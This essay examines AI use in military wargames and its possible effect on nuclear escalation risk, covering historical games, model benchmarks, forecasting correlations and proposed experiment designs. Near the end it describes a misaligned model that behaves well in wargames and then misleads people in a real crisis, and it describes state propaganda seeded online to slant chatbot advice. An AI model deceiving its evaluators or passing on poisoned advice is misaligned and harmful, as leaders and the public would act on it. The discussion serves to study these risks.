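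Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. After Blue sent an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender, Van Riper struck first. His missiles and explosive-laden speedboats sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, in about five to ten minutes. General Buck Kernan, who led the command, then told the umpires to refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to practise a landing within a 36-hour window and would have had nothing to support without a fleet. The umpires later forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and made it put its air defences in the open.

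Van Riper listed his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. The umpires recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they set the losses so that Blue kept just enough ships to continue. From July 29, the exercise director sent instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, so Blue no longer faced an enemy commander who could think and adapt.

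The simulation was unreliable too. A software flaw prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience reassessed the damage without those hits, the losses fell by only one ship. Blue also fired 117 interceptors at Red's ballistic missiles, but only 50 would have existed, even if the first batch had arrived a year ahead of schedule. Van Riper warned that "absolutely no conclusions" should be drawn from the success of those defences.

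Officials nevertheless told reporters that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The command conceded in its final report, which became public years later, that it had constrained Red so much that the ending was scripted and a Blue victory assured. Something similar had happened in Unified Vision, a 2001 game. The umpires assumed that future sensors would find Van Riper's 21 buried missiles, so they told him Blue had destroyed them all, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game supported its concepts. Anyone reading that claim would have needed to know about the missile ruling to see how weak the evidence for it was.

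But B. B. Bell, the Army general who commanded Blue and whose fleet Van Riper sank, called the exercise a "eureka" moment. He became a strong supporter of using red teams to challenge plans, and estimates that he set up at least 20 of them in later commands in Europe and Korea. Bell learned from the defeat, while official statements described the exercise as a success. Tracing how a game influenced policy therefore requires identifying who learned what, and from which version of events.

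### Do players choose as leaders would?

Weinberger could learn from Proud Prophet only if its players behaved somewhat as real leaders would. No one can check this directly for nuclear war, because no two states have fought one. The best substitute is the record of how senior officials behaved in games. Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines 26 such games, which Americans played between 1958 and 1972. The players almost never used nuclear weapons.

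Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarises the reasons Pauly found in the game records for not using nuclear weapons. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of a military need in 9, and damage to their reputation in 8. They raised ethical arguments in only 3 games and the danger of setting a precedent in 1. Real leaders have also refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, so the games seem to match reality.

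The match is weaker than it looks. One game concerned a "Poland crisis", but Pauly's published notes give few other details of the scenario. If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect American players to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. However, the designers of one game, DETEX, tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, and the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. This is better evidence of restraint than a game in which nobody had a reason to consider nuclear weapons.

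Players can take such games seriously. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the study of RAND's Cold War games, cites a survey at MIT in which 50 of 77 participants reported "intense" or "extreme" emotional involvement. A colleague of the RAND designers wrote that players judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* also quotes the director of the MIT games, who compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream and said the emotion took time to wear off. This suggests the effect fades, though perhaps not completely. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had taken part in Schelling's games only months before, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic they were. His comment is valuable because few people have experienced both a game and a real crisis, but it is one person's impression and does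 not show that he or anyone else made the same choices in both.

Results also depend on who plays. The senior officials Pauly studied were more cautious than Stanford undergraduates in similar games, so experiments on AI advice that use members of the public may overstate how readily a cabinet would use force, with or without AI.

The bias towards action that League and Dawson describe in War on the Rocks can exist even if officials are restrained about nuclear weapons. Players have set aside a day to make decisions and are expected to make a move each turn, whereas a real government can often wait. They may choose a forceful step every turn and still stop short of a nuclear strike. The bias doesn't always make a game wrong. In the Sigma games, Blue kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into submission, and the real United States did the same. But the bias makes how often players attacked poor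 evidence of how often leaders would.

The European Leadership Network commentary argues that games produce more realistic behaviour than surveys because players have to live with the consequences of their choices. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) also describes games as a way to study rare events. A single game can reveal a possible course of events that nobody had considered. Proud Prophet showed that people following an agreed doctrine could reach all-out nuclear war without wanting it, but it could not show how likely this was. Lawfare warns that most wargames are also not designed to uncover causes. To learn whether the doctrine caused the outcome in Proud Prophet, the Pentagon would have had to run the same game many times with and without that doctrine.

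### What changes when AI is in the game

Weinberger took only his memories of Proud Prophet back to his office, but an officer today may return to a headquarters that uses the same software as the game. This overlap is documented, since the US Air Force designed WarMatrix for both wargames and real planning, but its effect on decisions is an inference. A model that underestimates enemy missiles in a game could make the same mistake in a real plan, even if every player has forgotten the game and nobody has read the report. The overlap could also help, because a staff that discovers the fault in a game can correct it before the plan matters. Companies also replace their models often, so the same software may later run a different model, and the faults and strengths seen in the game may no longer apply.

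Using one AI umpire for every class makes it much more likely that a whole year of officers learns the same false lesson. Suppose 24 seminars play one scenario, and each human umpire has a one-in-five chance of teaching a false lesson, such as that a limited strike is safe. If the umpires' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least half the seminars learn the false lesson is about one in a thousand. If a single model with the same error rate umpires every game, and either misleads all the seminars or none, the chance that they all learn it is one in five. The average number of misled seminars is about five in both cases. Human umpires trained in the same doctrine also share mistakes, so the real difference is smaller than in this example.

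Using several models might not solve the problem. If Panda and Reddie are right that models escalate because of the text they were trained on, models from different companies could share the error. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and it doesn't establish how often models make the same mistakes. The Sigma findings were persuasive partly because different people, playing under different rules, kept reaching them. Agreement between models trained on the same text would be weaker evidence.

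An AI Red team might also make it easier to hide a scripted result. The public learned about Millennium Challenge because Van Riper objected, resigned his command and emailed colleagues, and somebody leaked the email to the *Army Times*. Many of the 90 people on his Red team were also angry. A language model ordered not to fire on transport aircraft will normally comply without complaining to anyone. A log may preserve its instructions, but somebody has to ask for the log and read it. This argument, too, is based on one historical case rather than on evidence from AI games.

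Trust may carry over from games as well. In Tao's experiment, a flawless record in practice made people readier to act on a false warning. This is evidence that a good record builds trust within a single session, on a single kind of task. It does not show that an officer who liked an AI adviser in a wargame will trust it in a real crisis a year later, with unfamiliar data and lives at stake. That is still a reasonable inference, since armed forces hold exercises so that habits will carry over into war, and trust in a tool is one of those habits. An adviser that performs well in games may also deserve some trust, if the games resemble the crisis and the umpire's rulings are sound.

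Bad experiences could carry over too. The team at the Army War College that nearly lost a game in 2025 by following an AI's plan may be more careful with the next AI plan. Bell knew that he had lost in 2002, and the defeat influenced how he tested plans for the rest of his career. But players whose AI gives them poor advice will learn from it only if the umpire's ruling or somebody in the debrief makes the failure clear.

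## The argument that AI in wargames raises the risk of catastrophe

An officer who brings trust in an AI adviser back from a wargame may also bring back the adviser's biases. The argument that this raises the risk of nuclear war has five premises:

1. AI in a wargame changes the players' judgement.
2. On balance, the change favours escalation.
3. The change carries over to leaders and the staff who advise them.
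4. Some of those leaders face a serious crisis with another nuclear power.
5. Escalation in such a crisis can become nuclear war.

Experiments support the claim that AI advice changes people's choices, but it is disputed whether the change favours escalation. Models playing without humans have often escalated, but GPT-4 was more cautious than the human committee in George Mason University's Taiwan game. The claim that the change carries over to leaders rests on inference and a few historical cases such as Proud Prophet. Few people doubt that nuclear powers will have crises or that a crisis could become a nuclear war, but it is unclear how likely each is.

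### Putting numbers on the argument

A short formula combines the premises:

Added yearly risk = P(crisis) × [P(escalation with AI influence) − P(escalation without)] × P(catastrophe given escalation)

P stands for probability. A crisis here is a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers, escalation means the crisis turns into major fighting between them, and a catastrophe is a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people.

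The following numbers are invented. Suppose a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year. A crisis escalates 5 per cent of the time if AI hasn't influenced the leaders and 6 per cent if it has, and 20 per cent of the crises that escalate end in catastrophe. Without AI, the risk of catastrophe is 2% × 5% × 20%, or 1 in 5,000 a year. AI adds 2% × (6% − 5%) × 20%, or 1 in 25,000 a year, which raises the risk by a fifth.

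Forecasters think nuclear war is more likely than that. In a survey described by Harvard's Belfer Center, experts gave a median 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war on this scale by 2045, or roughly 1 in 400 a year. If AI raised that risk by a fifth, it would add about 1 in 2,000 a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence, expert views and forecasts to estimate the chance of nuclear war at about 1.1 per cent a year. All these estimates are opinions about an event with almost no precedent.

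The result also changes with each assumption in the example:

| Change to the invented numbers | Effect on yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | Adds 1 in 25,000 |
| Chance of a crisis is 10%, not 2% | Adds 1 in 5,000 |
| Catastrophe follows 5% of escalations, not 20% | Adds 1 in 100,000 |
| AI raises escalation to 5.1%, not 6% | Adds 1 in 250,000 |
| AI lowers escalation to 4% | Removes 1 in 25,000 |

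The chance of a crisis depends partly on what counts as one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists military operations in three theatres under the shadow of nuclear weapons in 2025. Counting all three as crises would put the yearly chance far above 2 per cent, but a smaller share of crises would then escalate. The chance that escalation ends in catastrophe is harder to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study of how much skilled forecasters and subject experts disagree about nuclear use and its consequences, as a rough guide to the uncertainty.

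The difference in brackets is the least known term. Even its sign, which determines whether AI adds risk or removes it, is uncertain, whereas the other terms affect only the size of the answer. The difference would also be very hard to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 5 and 6 per cent at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 8,000 wargames with AI and another 8,000 without. Even then, they would have measured the behaviour of players in games rather than that of leaders.

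Forecasters can sometimes estimate a difference like this without an experiment. Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 per cent if it doesn't. Forecasters could estimate the effect of AI in wargames in the same way, but they would have far less history to draw on.

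A single number for escalation also obscures the different ways it can happen. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, uses 14 scenarios, which differ in, for example, whether a conventional war or another kind of crisis comes first. AI in wargames could make some of these scenarios more likely and others less likely.

#### With AI in the game, or in the crisis?

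Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to influence decisions about whether to go to war, which it could do through decision-support systems that inform leaders or automated defences that respond to an attack without human input. The two call this "imminent and inevitable", partly because AI is already common in other kinds of decision and states want to match their rivals, but they concede that it is speculative. They point out that international talks on military AI have mostly concerned weapons used during a war, and have rarely considered systems that help leaders decide whether to start one.

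If Erskine and Miller are right, leaders will consult AI in a crisis whether or not they have used it in a wargame. The wargame then affects the risk only through what leaders learned in it, such as how far to trust the system. It could add much less than one percentage point to the risk, or reduce the risk if leaders learned to check the system's advice. A study that compared leaders who had AI in a crisis with leaders who had none would therefore overstate the wargame's effect.

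### Biased advice

The simplest version of the argument is that an AI adviser favours force. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a named nuclear power and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

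No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Without human answers to the same questions, it is unclear whether that is more than experts would recommend. The models can't be ranked simply from cautious to aggressive, because Gemini chose both "no escalation" (58 per cent of its answers) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model.

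The models' inconsistency may matter more than their average. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. A cabinet will usually ask once, so a nuclear threat could appear in its advice by chance, and the players would have no reason to suspect that asking again might produce advice without one.

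Advice also depended on the country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea but in about 10 per cent for the United States. An earlier CSIS benchmark on a wider range of foreign policy questions found that models were most aggressive when acting for the United States or the United Kingdom, so a model's tendencies in one kind of crisis may not carry over to another. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences may reflect real doctrine, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. If one model advised an American Blue team and also played a North Korean Red team, Blue's players would get restrained advice and face a threatening opponent. They might conclude that the danger comes entirely from the other side, even though the same model produced both the advice and the threats.

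### Similar models on both sides

Biased advice is more dangerous if both sides receive it at the same moment. Suppose that, after the collision in the strait, fighting starts only if both cabinets stand firm. Each cabinet follows its adviser, which has a 20 per cent chance of recommending standing firm. If the advisers are independent, both recommend it 4 per cent of the time. That rises to 20 per cent if they always agree, which makes fighting five times as likely even though neither adviser is more aggressive on average. Agreement also has a benefit, because the chance that both recommend backing down rises from 64 to 80 per cent.

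In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found signs that models from different companies make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

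The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a surprising event gives nearly everyone an error in the same direction. Two people who answered "30 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had no sources in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that a claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected. Many models get some questions wrong simply because the questions are hard.

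The nuclear benchmark suggests more variety among models, with 27 of the 28 pairs giving significantly different answers on escalation. But two models can recommend threats at different rates and still recommend them in the same crises, and that overlap is what matters when rivals face each other. The country where a model was developed was a poor guide to its answers. GLM and DeepSeek, which threatened nuclear force most often, are Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which chose nuclear options least often.

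Rivals' models may also share some habits of reasoning if one side's models learned from the other's. Jamil Jaffer, who co-wrote the study of the George Mason Taiwan game, said in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a discussion by the think tank FDD, that several leading Chinese models had learned from the output of American ones. The benchmark's results show, however, that the models aren't interchangeable.

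Shared errors matter only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for evidence of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but this was explained by both being closer to the truth. The test had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. A cabinet with no record of accurate forecasts might be more easily influenced.

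Two governments using the same model might still get different advice, because each would supply its own intelligence and goals. The danger is greatest when the models share a tendency that leads both sides to misread each other. In Payne's tournament, for instance, models treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate. If both governments' AI advisers did that after the collision, each would tell its government that the other side had chosen to escalate.

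### Less time and weaker restraint

Garcia (2026), in a chapter for the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, treats AI in military decisions as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Garcia argues that AI speeds up operations, which pushes rivals to speed up too. In a crisis, leaders might feel forced to approve a response before they understand what has happened. States also keep their military AI secret, which leads others to assume the worst. Garcia lists other dangers, including hacked systems, false alarms and models that fail in situations unlike their training data.

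Garcia doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and writes about AI in military operations rather than in wargames. A wargame could add to the risk by teaching officers to expect a faster pace. The AI umpire at the US Army's staff college let officers practise more turns, but it may also have got them used to making each decision quickly.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that better early warning could do this and greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Speakers at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) were less worried about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision. Whether a cabinet uses the extra time to think may depend on its rival, because it will be reluctant to wait if it believes the rival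 will use the same time to strike first. Elbaum and Panter note that leaders often need to slow a crisis down so that tempers can cool.

AI might also weaken leaders' restraint about using nuclear weapons. A commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that people ordered to launch a nuclear weapon would feel less pressure if AI had supported the decision, and that this would probably lower the threshold for launching. This claim is plausible, but the commentary presents it as intuition. Johnson, in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, worries that if software keeps producing vivid and plausible paths to nuclear war, planners may come to treat very unlikely events as normal ones to prepare for. Jensen and colleagues have a similar concern about tools that readily suggest nuclear threats.

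Familiarity can also have the opposite effect, depending largely on how the games end. Players who repeatedly see a small nuclear strike lead to total war may become more careful, as Weinberger reportedly did after Proud Prophet.

The formula leaves out any change in nuclear restraint, because it fixes the chance that an escalated crisis ends in catastrophe at 20 per cent. If AI left the chance of escalation at 5 per cent but raised the chance that escalation ends in catastrophe to 22 per cent, the formula would give an added risk of zero. The correct figure would be 2% × 5% × 2%, or 1 in 50,000 a year.

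### Manipulated advisers

A foreign state could also deliberately try to influence the advice AI gives, for example by filling the internet with material that AI systems read. Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the conflicts over Gaza, Taiwan and Ukraine, and 52 per cent of the answers cited state-aligned propaganda. Leah Siskind, who presented the research, says this is partly because some news organisations block AI companies' software, while state media are free to read.

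At the same FDD event, Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue described a separate test of four chatbots with questions about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited Russian state media in response to about one in five queries, and did so more often when the questions were more slanted. Bodnar also described the Pravda network, a group of websites that has published about seven million articles and appears designed to influence chatbots.

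These numbers show that propaganda reaches AI systems, but not that it changes anyone's decisions. An AI may need to cite Russian state media to explain Moscow's position well or to play Russia in a wargame. The tests used public chatbots, while a military system on a classified network may have no access to those websites. Slanted material could still have entered the model during training. An opinion article in Breaking Defense warns that tools for detecting fake images can't catch this and that the only fix is to retrain the whole model. The claim about retraining seems too strong, since companies also change how models behave with smaller amounts of later training. But a military user would first have to notice the slant.

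If a foreign state, Red, could influence Blue's AI adviser, it would probably want the AI to recommend backing down rather than acting more aggressively. This could still cause a war if Red then pushed too far and Blue finally fought back. A third country that stood to gain from a war between Red and Blue would have a clearer reason to encourage escalation.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could mislead players without any foreign state's help. No published wargame appears to have caught a model doing this, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A good record in wargames would not prove a model safe, because it could behave well in games and then badly in a real crisis, when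 people had already come to trust it.

### People keep the final decision

Defenders of military AI often reply that it only advises. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller agree that hardly anyone wants to automate the decision fully. Most participants in Tao's experiment also rejected a trusted AI's advice to launch.

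Keeping a person in control reduces the risk only if that person would sometimes reject bad advice. Erskine and Miller argue that a president could still formally make the decision while AI supplies most of the data, conclusions and recommendations behind it. The president might then only endorse an output that nobody in the room can understand or check. They also think people tend to mistake fluent language for human reasoning, which would make the president defer even more.

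A president may receive conflicting advice from several AI systems, however. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, which could each build their own systems. They expect this to make the problem worse. It could also help, because disagreement between systems would at least show a leader that the answer is uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that the outcome depends on how the leader thinks. Flexible leaders who think in probabilities and rigid ones who follow a doctrine would differ in when they trust, question or override the same advice.

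### Human judgement is biased too

The argument compares leaders influenced by AI with leaders who are not, and the latter also make serious mistakes. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a European Leadership Network workshop where participants identified seven biases that matter in a nuclear crisis, including worst-case thinking, the assumption that an adversary always acts in bad faith, and the belief that one can control escalation precisely. If AI corrected even some of these biases, it could lower the risk of catastrophe.

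According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Holmes and Wheeler (2024) argue that AI could offer leaders an unemotional perspective and help them work out an adversary's motives, as long as people keep oversight. In the strait, an AI adviser might point out to an angry cabinet that sees only a threat that Red's patrol ships could be there to search for the missing sailors.

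Removing emotion could also remove restraint. Emery argued that emotion restrained the players in RAND's free-form game. Holmes and Wheeler accept that AI cannot feel fear or trust. Their proposal is safest if AI helps leaders understand an adversary's fear without making the leaders themselves less afraid of the consequences.

AI may also repeat human biases. Spiro found that models' answers were too high or too low on much the same kinds of question as people's answers had been before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because it covers only five categories of question, but it fits the fact that models learn from what people write.

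The workshop suggests that leaders may use AI to confirm what they already think, since participants tended to trust it when it agreed with them and dismiss it otherwise. Groups played through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also included warnings about points where bias might affect the decision. AI sometimes exposed hidden assumptions and sometimes made people overconfident.

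If leaders behave this way, AI would make both hawks and doves surer of themselves, and its effect on escalation would depend on who was in charge. The evidence is mostly what participants said afterwards about a prototype. They also played the rounds in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of what they noticed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with everyday decisions, talking even to a flattering AI moved people away from their first leaning, which is more encouraging.

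### More scenarios and better assumptions

AI might also reduce the risk by showing planners where their ideas about nuclear war are wrong. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a 2026 essay by Leo Keay, describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. Keay gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and has it weigh escalation against restraint. He repeats this hundreds of times under varying conditions.

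In these simulations, the state that used nuclear weapons first usually did so when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its own survival was at stake. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay argues that such work is useful for mapping the paths a war could take, not for predicting which one a real war will take. Nuclear strategy is based on very few real crises, so refusing to use AI would also carry a risk. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) similarly wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation, while keeping people in charge of launch decisions.

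Even hundreds of runs of a simulation can all contain the same error. Keay reports that tabletop exercises and separate analysis supported the finding about when states first use nuclear weapons. But the model drew on lessons from wargames, so if those lessons came from similar exercises, the agreement is less independent than it looks. The finding that nuclear strikes usually stay limited needs particular care because Proud Prophet cast doubt on a similar belief among American planners. If the finding is wrong, a leader who learned it from an AI simulation might be more willing to fire first.

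Keay's approach answers this well, because a simulation can be useful even if its frequencies are wrong. If one run in a thousand shows a path to war that nobody had considered, experts can examine that path without knowing how likely it is. They might find that a plan depends on a telephone line that would fail early in the war, and fix the problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. But a busy minister may see only a summary, and a line such as "nuclear use stayed limited in most runs" looks like a forecast, even if the analysts meant only to describe what the model had done.

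## Ways to measure and limit AI's influence on a game

Nobody has measured how much more or less often human teams escalate when an AI advises them, and the dispute over catastrophic risk depends on that number. In the 2025 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Peter Rautenbach proposes measuring it with experimental wargames, which researchers simplify and play many times while varying one factor, in this case whether the players have AI decision support. With simpler rules, researchers can run dozens or even hundreds more games than the traditional format allows, and can trace a difference in the results to the AI.

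A study of AI advice needs simple rules but free-form moves, even though these moves take longer to score. Rautenbach compares these games to chess, where strict rules leave room for creativity, but chess players cannot invent new moves. If Blue's cabinet chose from a menu, the joint search for the missing sailors would be listed for every team or for none, and the experiment could not detect whether an AI adviser made players overlook it.

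The method has precedents. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, describes a game developed by Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley, and others. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), reports a "quasi-experimental" game with 580 players that tested three hypotheses about emerging technologies. Armed forces keep much of their AI secret, so outside researchers would have to test a commercial model and hope that it resembles the one the military uses.

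### One crisis, three groups

Suppose researchers recruit teams of six officers and officials, give every team the strait crisis, and randomly assign each team to one of three groups.

| Group | What the team receives each turn |
|---|---|
| No adviser | News and intelligence |
| Human adviser | The same, plus an analyst with three options and forecasts |
| AI adviser | The same, plus a language model with three options and forecasts |

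The difference between the first and third groups measures the whole effect of having the AI. The difference between the second and third shows whether it matters that the adviser is a machine, but only if the analysts and the AI give the same advice. If the analysts wrote their own advice, the researchers couldn't tell whether players were responding to its content or its source. One solution is to have the model write all the lists beforehand and the analysts present them as their own work. The researchers would have to tell the players about this afterwards, and the analysts would still have to improvise when players asked questions.

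Most of the AI's advice should be sound, but on one turn it should contradict intelligence the players already have. Researchers can then count how often teams follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

Red's moves should come from a script, so that every team faces the same adversary. CSIS did this in its game about a rival's AI, but the script had Red escalate no matter what the players did, which made restraint pointless. A script with two branches, one for forceful moves by Blue and one for mild ones, would avoid this problem. The umpire can use written rules and the same die rolls for every team, as Epstein did to isolate the effect of the umpire's judgement.

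Teams write their orders in their own words, and two specialists who don't know which group a team belongs to place each order on an escalation ladder. The players shouldn't see the ladder's numbers. Payne hid them from the models because leaders think of "demonstration shots" rather than rungs, and a number might anchor the models' reasoning. The researchers also have to choose their main measure before the first game, for example whether a team ever orders an attack on Red's forces. An average score is riskier because a single reckless team could produce most of the difference between two groups. One nuclear strike scores 60 on the scale that Elbaum and Panter borrowed from Rivera's team.

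Researchers can also measure more directly how closely players follow advice. In the naval game of *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, the AI advisers suggest how many aircraft to send to each region, and the player types in a number. The difference between the two numbers shows how far the player departed from the advice. Diplomatic orders aren't numbers, but a log would show whether the adviser had listed an order before the player gave it.

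### How many teams

The sample consists of teams, not players, because six people arguing at one table don't give six independent answers. If p₁ is the share of teams that attack without an adviser and p₂ the share that attack with the AI, the number of teams needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 follows from two conventions, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

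| Teams that attack without an adviser and with the AI | Teams per group | Players in all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 9% and 31% | 48 | 864 |
| 9% and 20% | 157 | 2,826 |
| 9% and 14% | 635 | 11,430 |

The first row uses roughly the launch rates from Tao's experiment with the false warning about North Korea. The last row is pessimistic but plausible, because the confidence interval for the gap Tao found started at about five percentage points.

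The 214 experts who played the Taiwan Strait game of Lamparth and colleagues formed 48 teams, enough for only one group in the first row. The 580 players in the study by Schneider and colleagues would be enough for two groups. If the US Army War College put a class of 400 students into teams of six, it would need three classes to detect the largest effect and 29 to detect the smallest, and companies would replace the model many times before the 29th class arrived.

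The usual kind of professional game is too expensive for this study. CSIS estimates that one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and at $200,000 each, 144 games would cost about $29 million. The study would instead need games that last an afternoon and players whose employers will release them for that long.

A small study could also miss a real gap or exaggerate it. With 48 teams per group and a true gap of five points, researchers would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting it. To be statistically significant, the gap they measured would have to be at least about 14 points, nearly three times the real one. Testing the AI against both other groups, with a correction for making two comparisons, raises the number of teams needed per group in the first row from 48 to about 58.

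Researchers could use fewer players by comparing each team's plan before and after it sees the AI's advice. But teams that have already made a plan may respond differently from teams that start with the AI's list of suggestions. Planning first is itself a safeguard, so the experiment would measure the advice's effect with that safeguard in place, not in normal use.

### Fewer jobs for the AI

A designer who can't wait for such a study can limit what the AI does. Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025) mentions three uses raised at one panel discussion: imitating real decision-makers, analysing courses of action, and writing materials for a game that people otherwise run by hand. Some direct evidence now supports the third use.

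In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and colleagues asked wargaming experts to compare texts by people and by a language model for tasks across the life of a game. On every task where comparison was possible, the model's texts were at least as good as the human ones. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that models can support wargaming with little training, despite the dangers of putting them "in the driving seat".

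The finding is useful for institutions with few experienced designers, but it concerns the quality of the texts, not their effect on players. A well-written scenario can still leave out, for example, a neutral state that might inspect cargo, and experts who rate the text may not notice the omission. Keeping AI in a supporting role prevents it from launching a simulated strike by itself, but it still influences which problem the players face.

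### Before the players decide

Players who write down their own plan before the AI's list appears can't take their first idea from it. Umpires already do something similar. In a practice Epstein takes from the wargame designer Mouat, everybody estimates a move's odds independently, and all reveal their numbers at once. The evidence on whether this helps with AI advice is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, people answered first and still changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice, so committing to an answer doesn't fully prevent advice from changing it. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it didn't test whether the order matters. Ten minutes of private writing would also take a third of the discussion time that each committee had in George Mason's Taiwan game, and it would feel artificial to officers who consult a chatbot all day.

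To counter omissions, designers can require the adviser to list alternatives and at least one way out of the crisis. List A in the strait crisis included a withdrawal but dismissed it as weakness, so a better rule requires the same detail for every option and at least one exit that lets both governments save face. Prompts about de-escalation have reduced escalation among models playing alone, and George Mason's human players said they would have considered extra options. But no published experiment has compared human teams using advisers with and without this rule. The longer list takes time to read and may make the adviser look better than it is. If the model at headquarters has no such instruction, players will have practised with a more careful tool than the one they will use.

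Prompts can also influence a game without the sponsor knowing, so designers should show the sponsor which model and version they used, what they told it, and any weights in the prompt, such as how much the Red navy counts relative to the foreign ministry. George Mason's National Security Institute published this information for its Arctic game, so outsiders can see that ChatGPT, which played Russia, had a penalty for escalation. Players opposing Red should get this information only after the game, because if they knew Red's penalty, they would know how hard they could push.

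Disclosure probably helps reviewers more than players. In the *Science Advances* study of AI writing assistants, warning people about the assistant's bias did not stop it from shifting their views. Disclosure is also risky in classified games, where the prompt may contain intelligence about the adversary. Epstein proposes publishing a short statement on how an AI judge reached its rulings. For a wargame, the statement could include how often the AI umpire reverses itself and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. A minister who learns that the main finding rests on two rulings can give it less weight.

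### Rulings and the debrief

An umpire that runs on the same model as the adviser may confirm the adviser's mistakes and may also favour its writing. Epstein cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models favour their own text, and that this bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. Using a different model for the umpire is a precaution that takes almost no time. The benefit may be modest because models from different companies can share errors, and nobody has measured it in a wargame with human players. Epstein also cites Verga and colleagues (2024), who found that a panel of smaller models from different developers showed less bias as judges than one large model.

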